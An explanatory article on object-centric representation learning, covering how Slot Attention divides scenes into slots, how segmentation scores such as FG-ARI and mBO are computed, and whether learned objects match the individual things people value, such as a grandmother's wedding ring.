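# Object-centric representation learning and whether learned objects match the things people value

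## What is object-centric learning, and why ask whether its objects are the ones people value?

Object-centric learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a model to represent a scene as a set of separate objects, usually without labels marking where the objects are. Most of the work concerns images and video. Given a photograph of a desk, a successful model produces one description for the mug and another for the lamp. An ordinary vision model produces a description of the whole picture, and someone would still have to work out from it which parts belong to the mug.

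Researchers want separate descriptions partly because people perceive the world as objects from infancy, and a model that does something similar might cope better with familiar things in new combinations or learn from fewer examples. There is less evidence for these benefits than the enthusiasm for them suggests. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) reported a consistent lack of evidence that object-centric methods let models learn from less data or help to identify causes. They also observed that the field mostly measures its progress by how well a model separates the objects in an image.

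Another reason to care about learned objects is that people usually describe their goals by naming things, such as a particular house or a particular child. An AI system acting on those goals needs to pick out the same house and child, and a high score for separating objects in images does not show that it can.

### How a neural network represents a scene

A neural network represents an image as lists of numbers, called vectors. Many current vision models are vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of small patches and compute one vector for each patch, mixing in information from the other patches. These vectors are called the model's dense features. This format doesn't mark where one object ends and the next begins. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that large pretrained vision models generally have this distributed form.

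An object-centric model also condenses the N patch vectors into a much smaller number of slots, which are interchangeable vectors, each meant to describe one object. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) uses seven slots per image in its standard setup. The most common method, Slot Attention, makes the slots compete for patches. Each slot comes with a mask, the set of pixels that the model assigns to that object. Segmentation, an older computer vision task, produces only masks, whereas object-centric learning also gives each object its own representation.

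A toy network shows why this might matter. Suppose four units stand for red, green, apple and pear, in that order, and each takes the value 1 when its feature is present. A red apple gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and a green pear gives (0, 1, 0, 1). If the network adds the two to describe the whole scene, it gets (1, 1, 1, 1). A green apple beside a red pear gives the same total, so the description no longer shows which colour goes with which fruit. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, use the apple and pear to illustrate this problem, which they call the superposition catastrophe, following earlier work on the brain. Using two slots avoids the problem because one holds the apple's numbers and the other holds the pear's.

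Besides keeping the descriptions separate, Greff and colleagues want them to share a common format so that the model can compare any two objects. They also want each description to keep a stable identity over time, so that new information about an object goes to the right description.

In large networks the contrast is less stark than in the toy one. Greff and colleagues held that existing networks could not flexibly bind features into objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, put a version of that claim to the test on vision transformers without slots. They trained a small classifier, or probe, on the vectors x and y of two patches. The probe estimates the probability that both patches lie on the same object as

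σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the number b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. On a model called DINOv2-Large the probe was right about 90.2% of pairs. Answering "different objects" every time would have scored 72.6%. The probe also did better than one that compared only the patches' categories, which suggests that the features help to separate two objects of the same kind. On a model with a different training objective, the masked autoencoder, accuracy reached only 76.3%, so the ability seems to depend on how engineers train the network.

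That result weakens the broad claim that networks need slots to encode objects. But a yes or no for each pair of patches does not by itself give a list of objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal fades as two patches of the same object lie further apart, that it is weaker on large objects, and that it groups parts with their wholes. The pairwise answers can therefore be inconsistent. Each patch along a long table may count as bound to its neighbour while the two ends do not, and someone would then have to decide how many objects there are.

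Slots don't currently make a model better at describing pictures, either. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues connected a language model to ungrouped features and to several kinds of slots, and trained each combination to caption photographs and answer questions about them. Ungrouped features scored 104.06 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, and the best slots scored 100.16. On the questions, ungrouped features scored 49.28% and the best slots 48.63%. The gaps are small, but they give engineers little reason to replace ungrouped features with slots for these tasks.

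Another problem is deciding which objects the model should find. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have no agreed definition of an object, and Greff and colleagues settle for a functional one. They define an object as a portion of the input whose parts predict one another well but depend little on what surrounds them. For example, if some balloons are in front of a forest, the visible half of a balloon is good evidence of what the hidden half looks like, but the forest is no evidence of a balloon that is entirely out of view.

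More than one way of dividing a scene can meet this criterion. It is useful to treat a stack of chairs as one object when moving it to another room, and as several when counting seats. Each chair can also be divided into a back, a seat and legs. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues point out that training a model to reconstruct its input does not identify any of these divisions as the right one, and that a slot can be useful for reconstruction without corresponding to anything a person would recognise as an object.

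### Goals are about things

A grandmother is stirring a pot of soup in her kitchen while her grandchildren sing. She is wearing her wedding ring, and a banknote lies on the table. Her family cares about many things in the room. Suppose they ask a household robot to keep the ring safe while she washes up. If the robot's model has a single entry for the hand and ring together, it has no object that corresponds to the one in the request. The model might still predict the hand's movements very well.

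Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that people and machines have to align their concepts before they can align their values, because what a person values depends on the concepts she uses to understand her situation. In their example, a pedestrian is standing in a bicycle lane, and an observer who assumes that she knows about the lane might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

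Rane and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some routes ran through gaps in the walls, and a simulated walker that did not recognise the gaps could not always reach the pink goal, which it preferred. A standard algorithm for inferring goals from behaviour assumes that the walker plans with a correct map, so it wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the walker preferred yellow. A second algorithm inferred the walker's goal and its map together, and got the preference right. When they showed the same routes to 100 people, the people's judgements were closer to those of the second algorithm.

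The experiment concerns what a walker understands about where it can go, so it provides little direct evidence about how a model divides an image into objects. But it does show that inferring someone's values depends on understanding her concepts, since an observer with the wrong account of those concepts drew the wrong conclusion about her values. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to the relation between people and AI systems in general.

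The things a person or model represents the world as containing, both kinds of thing and particular things, are usually called its ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to states of its ontology, or to entities within it, and asks what happens when the agent replaces that ontology with a better one. His example is an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell how well a given state meets its goal. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goals are stated in terms that its new model of the world no longer contains. De Blanc proposed a method for translating the old goal into the new terms. People can face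 such crises too. *Ontological Crisis*, an entry by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness in an online reference on AI alignment, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild goals that depended on that faith.

A model update can cause a crisis of this kind without any new physics. The robot's model might represent the ring as a separate object on Monday and, after an update, as part of the hand on Tuesday. A mismatch can also exist without an update. *Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the position that people and AI systems each build their own picture of which entities a scene contains, and that these pictures do not automatically align. It recommends building a point at which the two pictures can interact, instead of trying to teach a model the one right ontology.

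### Four questions about a thing

A claim that a learned object matches a human one can be about at least four things: where the object's boundary lies, what kind of object it is, whether it is still the same object later, or whether anyone values it as that object.

Philosophers discuss much of this as individuation, which means settling what counts as one thing, and where it ends and another begins. In *Sameness and Substance Renewed*, Wiggins uses "individuate" for what a thinker does in isolating a thing in experience, drawing its boundaries in space and time and distinguishing it from other things. Wiggins also asks what it takes for the thinker to single out that thing again as the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sortals* distinguishes this cognitive sense from a metaphysical one, which concerns what makes a thing the individual it is. Masks and slots bear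 on the cognitive sense, because they may help a system single out a ring but do not determine what makes it that ring.

Masks most directly show where an object's boundaries are. A good mask for the ring includes the gold and leaves out the finger. But there can be several good masks, because someone might want to pick up the pot, the pot with its lid on, or the pot with the soup in it.

Choosing between such answers often requires knowing what kind of thing is in question. The logician Gottlob Frege illustrated this with a pile of playing cards, in a passage that appears in *Identity, Individuality, and Unity*. If someone hands over the pile and asks for the number, the question has no definite answer until they say whether they mean cards or complete packs. A sortal is a kind term that supplies a way to count its members and to tell whether one is the same as before. "Dog" and "ring" are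 sortals and "red" is not. By most accounts "coffee" is not one either, although people can count coffees once the context makes clear that they mean cups. Philosophers use the term in conflicting ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and some put counting first while others put a thing's essence or its survival first.

Sameness over time is a separate matter because two things can be exactly alike and still be two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Persistence in Time* distinguishes numerical identity, being one and the same thing, from qualitative identity, being alike. A thing can also change a great deal and remain itself. In Aristotle's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity over time* (2008) describes it, a house survives a coat of paint but not burning to ashes. A thing's persistence conditions are the changes it can undergo and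 still be the same thing. Greff and colleagues give the example of a game in which a player hides a ball under one of three identical cups and moves the cups around. To find the ball, you have to keep track of which cup is which even though they look the same.

How much people value an object can depend on sameness of this kind. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* describes experiments in which researchers used a conjurer's trick to persuade young children that a machine could copy any object. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, children showed no preference between a toy and its duplicate unless the toy was the one they took to bed every night. One child in four would not let the machine copy a favourite object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. The original and the supposed copy had the same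 shape and belonged to the same kind, so a model that recorded only those properties would have no basis for predicting which one the child wanted.

Lowe (2012), in *Non-Individuals*, defines an individual as something that is unambiguously one entity of its kind, where there is also a fact of the matter as to which one it is. Some values attach to individuals in this sense, while others do not require both conditions. A unit of value is something that a value is about and that people count or follow over time as one. The wedding ring is a unit of value for the grandmother, who would not accept another ring in its place. A shopkeeper counts banknotes as units but has no interest in following any particular note. A dealer who buys gold by weight values the gold without treating any piece of it as a unit.

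A model can get some of this right and the rest wrong. For example, it might outline the ring perfectly and classify it as a ring, but a week later treat a replica as the same object.

Each of the five things in the kitchen will test a different part of the match between learned objects and valued ones. The grandmother tests whether a system can follow one person through changes that may leave little of her appearance intact. Her ring tests whether it can keep a particular thing distinct from a perfect copy. The soup is stuff, which people measure rather than count, so it tests a format that expects separate objects. The banknote looks like printed paper, so it tests whether a model can find in an image something that is money only because people and institutions treat it as money. The grandchildren's singing is an event that they produce together and that ends when they stop, so it tests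 whether what people value has to be an object at all.

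## How do slot-based models divide a scene into objects?

A slot-based model divides a photograph of the grandmother's kitchen by sorting the patch vectors into groups, one for each slot. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual method in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It resembles k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. In Slot Attention, the slots act as the centres, but several slots can share a patch, and training adjusts how the model compares patches with slots.

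### Sharing out the patches

Suppose there are N patch vectors x₁, …, x_N and K slots s₁, …, s_K. The model draws each slot's starting value at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread it learns in training. Because all slots share this distribution, none is reserved for a particular kind of object, such as pots, and a user can add slots after training. Their order is also arbitrary, so the ring may be in slot 3 in one photograph and slot 5 in the next.

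The model then goes through several rounds, usually three. In each round it multiplies every patch vector by two learned matrices to get a key k(xᵢ) and a value v(xᵢ), and multiplies every slot by a third to get a query q(sⱼ). Keys and queries are for matching, while values carry the content that the slots will take in. The score for patch i and slot j is the dot product of key and query, divided by the square root of their length D:

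Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ)·q(sⱼ) / √D

A function called softmax turns the scores into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the shares of any one patch add up to 1. A slot can gain part of a patch only if other slots lose it, which is what researchers mean when they say that slots compete. Ordinary attention takes the softmax over the patches instead, which would let every slot concentrate on the same patch. When Locatello and colleagues tried that version, performance fell significantly.

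Each slot then receives the weighted mean of the values, with its shares as the weights:

uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

Dividing by the slot's total share keeps a slot that covers a whole wall on the same scale as one that covers a ring. Finally, a small recurrent network called a gated recurrent unit combines uⱼ with the slot's previous contents to give the new slot. It has learned how much of the old contents to keep. The full version also normalises the vectors at several points and can pass each slot through one more small network.

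Training needs no labels. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from the final slots, and training adjusts all the learned parts to reduce the mean squared difference between the reconstruction and the original.

### Two rounds by hand

A small example with three features, (1, 0), (1, 0.2) and (0, 1), shows how the groups form. The first two might come from neighbouring patches of the pot and the third from the table. Slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the learned matrices, multiply each dot product by 5 instead of dividing it by √D, and replace each slot outright with its weighted mean.

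In the first round the feature (1, 0) scores 5 × 0.6 = 3 with slot A and 5 × 0.4 = 2 with slot B. Slot A's share is therefore e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.73, and slot B gets the other 0.27. The feature (1, 0.2) scores 3.4 and 2.6, which gives slot A 0.69. The feature (0, 1) scores 2 and 3, which gives slot A only 0.27. Slot A's shares add up to 1.69, so its new value is

[0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.69 × (1, 0.2) + 0.27 × (0, 1)] / 1.69 = (0.84, 0.24).

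The same calculation moves slot B to (0.44, 0.61). In the second round the scores for (1, 0) are 4.20 and 2.21, and the gap between the slots has doubled.

| Feature | Slot A's share, round 1 | Slot A's share, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | 0.14 |

After this round slot A is at (0.93, 0.17) and slot B at (0.25, 0.78). A third round would give slot A 0.97 and 0.94 of the first two features and 0.04 of the third. Slot A began only slightly closer to the pot's features, but each round moves it towards the features it already holds most of.

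The slots need different starting points, which the random start provides. If both had started at the same point, they would have received equal shares of everything and stayed identical. The result also depends on the multiplier. With the formula's own factor, 1/√2 or about 0.7 for vectors with two entries, the slots in this example would drift together instead of apart. A trained model can avoid this by learning matrices that make the scores larger.

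### Scoring a division

To judge the masks, researchers compare them with masks that people have drawn or that came with a computer-generated scene. Two scores are standard.

The foreground adjusted Rand index, or FG-ARI, ignores the background and looks at pairs of pixels on objects. Let P be the number of such pairs, T the number that lie on the same true object, S the number that the model puts in the same mask, and C the number that meet both conditions. A random shuffling of the model's labels would be expected to give C a value of E = TS/P. The score measures how far the model improves on that:

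FG-ARI = (C − E) / ((T + S)/2 − E)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, and researchers often report it as a percentage. To compute mean best overlap (mBO), they find the mask that best fits each true object, divide the area the two share by the area they cover together, and average the results over all true objects.

Suppose a picture contains a pot and a jug, each covering four pixels. The eight object pixels form 28 pairs, and in 12 of these both pixels lie on the same object. If a model outlines the pot correctly but cuts the jug into two halves, it groups S = 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 pairs together. Both pixels in each of these pairs do lie on the same object, so C = 8 too. Then E = 12 × 8 / 28 = 3.43, and FG-ARI is (8 − 3.43) / (10 − 3.43) = 0.70. The pot's best overlap is 1 and the jug's is 0.5, so mBO is 0.75. The table shows three other outcomes.

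| The model's masks | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| Both objects exact | 1 | 1 |
| Pot exact, jug cut into halves | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| One mask over both objects | 0 | 0.50 |
| Each object whole, with four background pixels added to each mask | 1 | 0.50 |

The problem in the last row is common. *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that Slot Attention could separate objects cleanly in one training run and mix them with the background in another, with only the random seed changed. The paper calls this mixing "bleeding", and FG-ARI does not detect it.

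FG-ARI also does not distinguish splitting objects from merging them. If the annotator had counted the jug's lid and body as two objects of two pixels each, and the model had made one mask for the whole jug, the score would again be 0.70. In *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed also reporting precision, which falls when a model merges objects, and recall, which falls when it splits them.

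In crowded scenes, FG-ARI can be higher for a model that merges objects than for one that splits them. With ten objects of four pixels each, a model that merges them into five pairs scores 0.55, while one that cuts each object in half scores 0.48, although both have an mBO of 0.5. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) leaves FG-ARI out of its main results for this reason, even though its method raised the score from 32.24 to 64.11 on one dataset.

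Subject to those cautions, Slot Attention does very well on simple pictures. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to six plain solids, Locatello and colleagues reported an FG-ARI of 98.8%. Their stripped-down version without the learned matrices, the normalisation or the recurrent unit, which is close to the hand calculation above, scored 75.5%. Simple clustering of the features therefore accounts for much of the score on these scenes, and the learned parts add the rest.

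### Why the slots tend to hold objects

Nothing in Slot Attention's rounds refers to objects. Locatello and colleagues say that the method does not distinguish between clustering by object, colour or region of space, and that the training task has to lead it to cluster by object. So there has to be some reason why dividing a picture into objects makes it easier to reconstruct.

In *MONet*, Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019) described a network that produces masks one after another, each covering part of what the earlier masks left over. A variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it, processes each masked region in turn. To see why this might favour objects, the researchers supplied the masks and trained only the autoencoder, on pictures of a room containing a few solids. It reconstructed the pictures much better with the correct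 masks than when it processed the whole picture in one pass, and it did worst with masks taken from a different picture. The correct masks probably help because walls and solids recur from picture to picture, so a small network that processes them one at a time can reuse what it has learned.

*Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other model, IODINE. It starts with a guess for all the slots at once, then repeatedly decodes them, compares the result with the picture, and corrects the slots. MONet and IODINE generate images in the same way but differ in how they work out the slots (*Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences*, 2020). Slot Attention kept IODINE's decoder but replaced the repeated decoding with the rounds of attention described above. On CLEVR6, it matched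 IODINE's score and took about a day to train instead of a week on the same number of processors.

The decoder in question is deliberately weak. Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, proposed copying a vector to every position of a grid, attaching the horizontal and vertical coordinates of each position, and running a small convolutional network over the result. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image.) In a slot-based model the decoder does this separately for each slot, and produces a colour μᵢⱼ and a mask value πᵢⱼ for pixel i and slot j. The mask values at each pixel add up to 1, and the final colour is the weighted sum

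x̂ᵢ = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ μᵢⱼ.

A decoder like this can draw a plain pot from one slot but not a whole kitchen. The model therefore does best when it gives each slot a region that a few numbers can easily describe. In pictures of plain solids, most of these regions are the solids themselves.

A slot-based model may reconstruct an image well without finding any objects if its decoder can draw the whole scene. Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020), in *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*, tested this with GENESIS, a relative of MONet. With the broadcast decoder, GENESIS divided scenes into objects whether it described each component's appearance with a vector of 1 number or 256. With a more powerful decoder, it found objects only when the vectors were very short. With longer vectors, it put the entire picture into one component and still reconstructed it well.

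*Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (Singh, Deng and Ahn, 2021) describes the same difficulty as a dilemma. A weak decoder encourages slots to separate objects but blurs the image, while a stronger convolutional decoder sharpens the image but tends to produce slots that capture all of it. The paper's model, SLATE, converts the image into a sequence of discrete codes and uses a Transformer decoder to predict each code from the slots and the preceding codes. Its slots separated objects about as well as those trained with a weak decoder, or better, and its images were much more realistic. Decoder strength alone therefore doesn't determine whether slots separate objects, although the paper doesn't fully explain why the Transformer decoder keeps them separate.

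Later researchers have used pretrained image generators as decoders. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. It adds a separate vector for the background and general style so that the slots can mainly represent objects. The bottleneck used to come from a weak decoder, but it now comes partly from how researchers divide information between the slots and other parts of the model.

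### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Photographs are much harder to divide into objects than images of plain solids. A striped apron has several colours, and its white stripes may match the wall behind it, so grouping pixels by colour splits the apron and can merge the white stripes with the wall.

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) tested existing models on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with annotated objects. Slot Attention produced masks that had little to do with the contents. SLATE began to form meaningful groups, but the researchers had to stop its training early because more training made the groups worse. Their own model, DINOSAUR, changes what the decoder has to reproduce. A vision transformer, already trained on unlabelled images by a method called DINO, turns the picture into patch features h. The decoder produces its own version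 y from the slots, and training minimises

‖y − h‖².

These features vary less within an object than pixels do. Two patches of the apron can have similar features even if one is blue and the other white, so a slot that covers the whole apron needs to store little information to reproduce them.

Several checks suggest that reconstructing features instead of pixels made the difference. With the pretrained transformer but a pixel-reconstruction target, Slot Attention produced striped masks. A different encoder, trained from scratch to reconstruct the features, did about as well as the pretrained one. The pretraining method mattered less, with four methods giving FG-ARI scores between 37.7 and 40.9 on COCO. The masked autoencoder scored lowest. In a probing test, this kind of model had also shown a weaker signal of which patches belong together.

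In the comparison that Chatzisavvas and colleagues compiled, Slot Attention has an mBO of 17.2 on COCO and DINOSAUR has 32.3. Reconstructing a pretrained model's features has become the usual approach, and *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) calls it a new paradigm for the field. How the slots divide a scene then depends largely on the pretrained model. If that model gives a ring and the finger beneath it nearly the same features, training does little to make the slots separate them.

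The choice of decoder also affects which things share a slot. DINOSAUR can use either a simple decoder that handles each slot separately or a Transformer decoder that handles them jointly. The paper reports mBO against masks of individual objects and against masks that join all objects of the same kind. On COCO, replacing the simple decoder with the Transformer raised the individual-object score from 27.7 to 31.6 and the same-kind score from 30.9 to 39.7. The larger gain in the same-kind score reflects the Transformer decoder's tendency to put related objects, such as two people, in one slot. The simple decoder was better at keeping them apart, with an FG-ARI of 66.0 against the Transformer's 55.7 on MOVi-C, a set of computer-generated scenes of realistic objects.

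That tendency could matter a good deal in the kitchen, where the grandmother cares about each of her three grandchildren separately. When the children stand together, a single slot for "the grandchildren" may be an efficient way to reproduce their similar features, and it would raise the score for kinds.

### How many slots?

Researchers have to choose the number of slots before training starts. DINOSAUR uses seven for COCO. Many COCO photographs contain dozens of objects, so some objects have to share a slot.

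Zimmermann and colleagues tested how the number of slots affects Slot Attention by trying 225 combinations of training and test slot numbers on CLEVR. Scenes in CLEVR contain up to ten solids, so the model needs about eleven slots, including one for the background. Training with far too many slots made the model split objects into parts, such as the separate sides of a cube, while training with far too few made it merge some objects and split others. Changing the number after training fixed neither problem. But a model trained with about the right number could take extra slots later with little harm, so one option is to train on scenes where the number of objects is known and add slots for more crowded scenes.

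Locatello and colleagues had earlier found the model fairly robust when they trained it with eleven slots instead of seven on scenes of up to six objects. This is compatible with the results of Zimmermann and colleagues, because the damage they describe appears mainly when the number of slots is far off. For photographs of ordinary homes, though, nobody knows the right number in advance, and it changes from room to room.

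Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how well a model separates objects. In the CLEVR experiments, its correlation with FG-ARI was only 0.45, because a model that cuts objects into pieces can still reproduce a picture very well. Changing the task helped more. When Zimmermann and colleagues asked models to predict how a scene would look from another camera position, performance fell noticeably only when there were far too many slots, such as 48 where five would do. They suggest this is because all parts of an object are always seen from the same viewpoint, so the model gains nothing by separating them. Giving a video version of the model boxes around the objects in the first frame also helped.

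Chatzisavvas and colleagues take another approach, which is to start with more slots than necessary and merge those that overlap. Let pₙ and qₙ be two slots' shares of patch n. Their overlap is

Σₙ pₙqₙ / Σₙ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ).

In the example worked by hand, the overlap between slots A and B falls from 0.25 in the first round to 0.14 in the second as they separate. Two slots that split every patch equally would score 0.33. The method starts merging slots only after they have stabilized. It finds the pair with the greatest overlap and, if that overlap exceeds a threshold based on the overlaps seen in training, replaces the two slots with their average, weighted by each slot's total share of the patches. It then adds their shares together and repeats the process until no pair is above the threshold.

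Adding this merging step to DINOSAUR raised mBO for individual objects from 44.0 to 47.8 on PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs. Applying it only after training gave 46.0. On the version of mBO that treats objects of the same kind as one, merging raised the score from 51.2 to 55.3, but switching off surplus slots without merging them left it at 51.15, so the improvement does not come just from having fewer slots.

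The advantage over other recent methods is smaller. SPOT, a successor to DINOSAUR that trains its encoder on its decoder's masks, reached 49.5 on MOVi-C with merging. Another way of combining SPOT's regions had reached 49.0, and the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Merging made a more visible difference when the researchers used slots to edit pictures. Deleting an object's slot removed the whole object if slots had been merged, but otherwise could leave part of the object behind because other slots still held that part. A household robot would face a similar problem if it stored half its information about the pot in a slot that it never consults.

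Merging can't separate two children who share a slot, because the method has no step that splits slots. It also won't join a chair's back and seat if they are in different slots that barely overlap. Because the threshold is the same for every picture in a dataset, the method can't divide a stack of chairs more or less finely to suit the task.

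## How well do learned objects match the ones people label?

Segmentation models, which learn from annotated masks, currently match people's masks much better than slot-based models do.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared slot-based models with segmentation models on MOVi-C, whose scenes contain 3 to 10 scanned objects, and MOVi-E, whose scenes contain 11 to 23. The slot-based models were DINOSAUR; SlotDiffusion, which has a diffusion decoder; and FT-DINOSAUR, which also adjusts DINOSAUR's encoder during training. The segmentation models were High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which can return several masks for a single click. Neither was trained on MOVi scenes.

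| Model | Trained on masks? | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | No | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | No | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | No | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | Yes | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | Yes | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

On MOVi-E, the best slot model reached an mBO of 29.9, compared with 63.8 for HQES and 69.7 for SAM. The gap is smaller in FG-ARI, which ignores the background, so much of the mBO gap probably comes from slots spilling over the edges of objects. Slots are also limited by the coarse grid of patches, which may be only 16 by 16 for a whole picture, so a ring can take up less than one patch.

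Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that segmentation models have largely met the field's original goal of isolating objects. But HQES learned from about 151,000 images with masks that people had annotated. SAM learned from 11 million images, and although software drew most of their masks, it had first learned from masks that people made. The comparison therefore shows that a model can learn how people divide scenes if it sees enough examples, but not that it could find the same objects without people.

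Rubinstein and colleagues think the field should use whatever data it has. They point out that infants don't learn about objects from still pictures alone, but also use cues such as motion and depth. However, those cues come from the scene itself, whereas a mask reflects what an annotator decided to count as one thing. The difference doesn't matter to someone who just needs good outlines, but it is central to whether the objects people label can be found in the scene without their labels.

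### Using masks to ignore a misleading background

Image classifiers often rely on the background, so they may mistake a water bird standing in a forest for a land bird. To reduce this problem, Rubinstein and colleagues developed OCCAM, which cuts out each masked region, places it on a grey background and crops the picture around it. OCCAM then picks the region that seems to hold the main object and classifies it with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

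OCCAM can pick the region in two ways. One is to use several CLIP models and take the region whose class they are most certain about. The other is to look up the correct answer and take the region for which CLIP gives that answer the highest probability. Nobody could use the second method in practice, and it gives the classifier several chances to be right. Rubinstein and colleagues use it to estimate how well the masks would work if the right one were always picked.

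| Masks | Region picked | Waterbirds (%) | ImageNet-9 (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole picture | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Without the answer | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| HQES | Without the answer | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | With the answer | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES | With the answer | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

The Waterbirds column gives accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier gets wrong most often. HQES masks did better than slot masks throughout. The best results, including 100% on another test, UrbanCars, depend on knowing the correct answer. Without it, the gains are smaller, and on ImageNet-9 both sets of masks gave lower accuracy than the whole picture. The improvement on ImageNet-D is large with or without it.

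Similarly, a household robot with a perfect mask for everything in the kitchen would still have to work out which mask covers the ring.

### Slots on unfamiliar pictures

Slot models come closer to SAM on photographs. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2024) introduced FT-DINOSAUR and tested how well slot models transfer to pictures unlike their training data. It appeared at a conference in 2025 as *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*.

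The original DINOSAUR keeps its encoder fixed because the decoder has to reproduce the encoder's features, and training both together had made the slots collapse. FT-DINOSAUR can train the encoder because a frozen copy supplies the targets. Before this training, the features for different people's heads tended to be similar. Afterwards, the features differed more between individuals of the same kind, which would help separate three grandchildren standing together. Simple clustering of the features reached an FG-ARI of 34.0 on COCO, up from 27.4.

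Didolkar and colleagues trained the model on COCO and tested it on eight datasets, including COCO. Its average FG-ARI was 67.8, against 76.1 for SAM, but its average mBO was only 42.5, against 73.2 for SAM. On COCO, its FG-ARI was higher than SAM's, at 48.8 against 44.9. Because the model was trained without masks, this is decent evidence that unlabelled pictures contain some of the divisions people make.

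Didolkar and colleagues still helped the model by setting the number of slots for each dataset to suit how many objects they expected, which roughly determines how finely the model divides a scene. More data seems unlikely to close the remaining gap. When they trained DINOSAUR on larger and larger parts of COCO, its performance on unfamiliar datasets stopped improving at about 16,000 images.

### Slots or patches for a language model

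A slot is supposed to describe an object as well as outline it. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested these descriptions by connecting four slot methods to language models and asking questions about pictures. For comparison, they connected the same language models to the dense features that each method starts from. They trained every combination the same way, so differences in the answers should come from the visual input.

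The largest gaps appeared on RefCOCO, where the model has to locate whatever a phrase describes, much as the robot must when someone asks it to look after the ring on the table. With Phi-4 as the language model, dense features from DINOv2 scored 65.5 on the main part of the test, while the best slots, from FT-DINOSAUR, scored 43.9. Even dense features from the older DINO model scored slightly higher than the slots, at 46.2. The same slots trailed by much less, 82.5 to 86.8, on POPE, which asks whether a picture contains a certain kind of object, so they seem to lose more information about where objects are than about which objects are present.

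One possible explanation is that seven slots are too few. Dey and colleagues tested this by running FT-DINOSAUR with 64 and then 144 slots. Its score on CV-Bench, which includes counting and spatial questions, rose from 55.5 to 57.3 and then fell to 56.9, still below the 59.2 of dense features. Results on two other question-answering tests followed a similar pattern. More slots did make it easier to read off an object's category, with accuracy rising from 49% to 69%. The experiment didn't include RefCOCO, so it is unclear how much of the largest gap comes from having so few slots.

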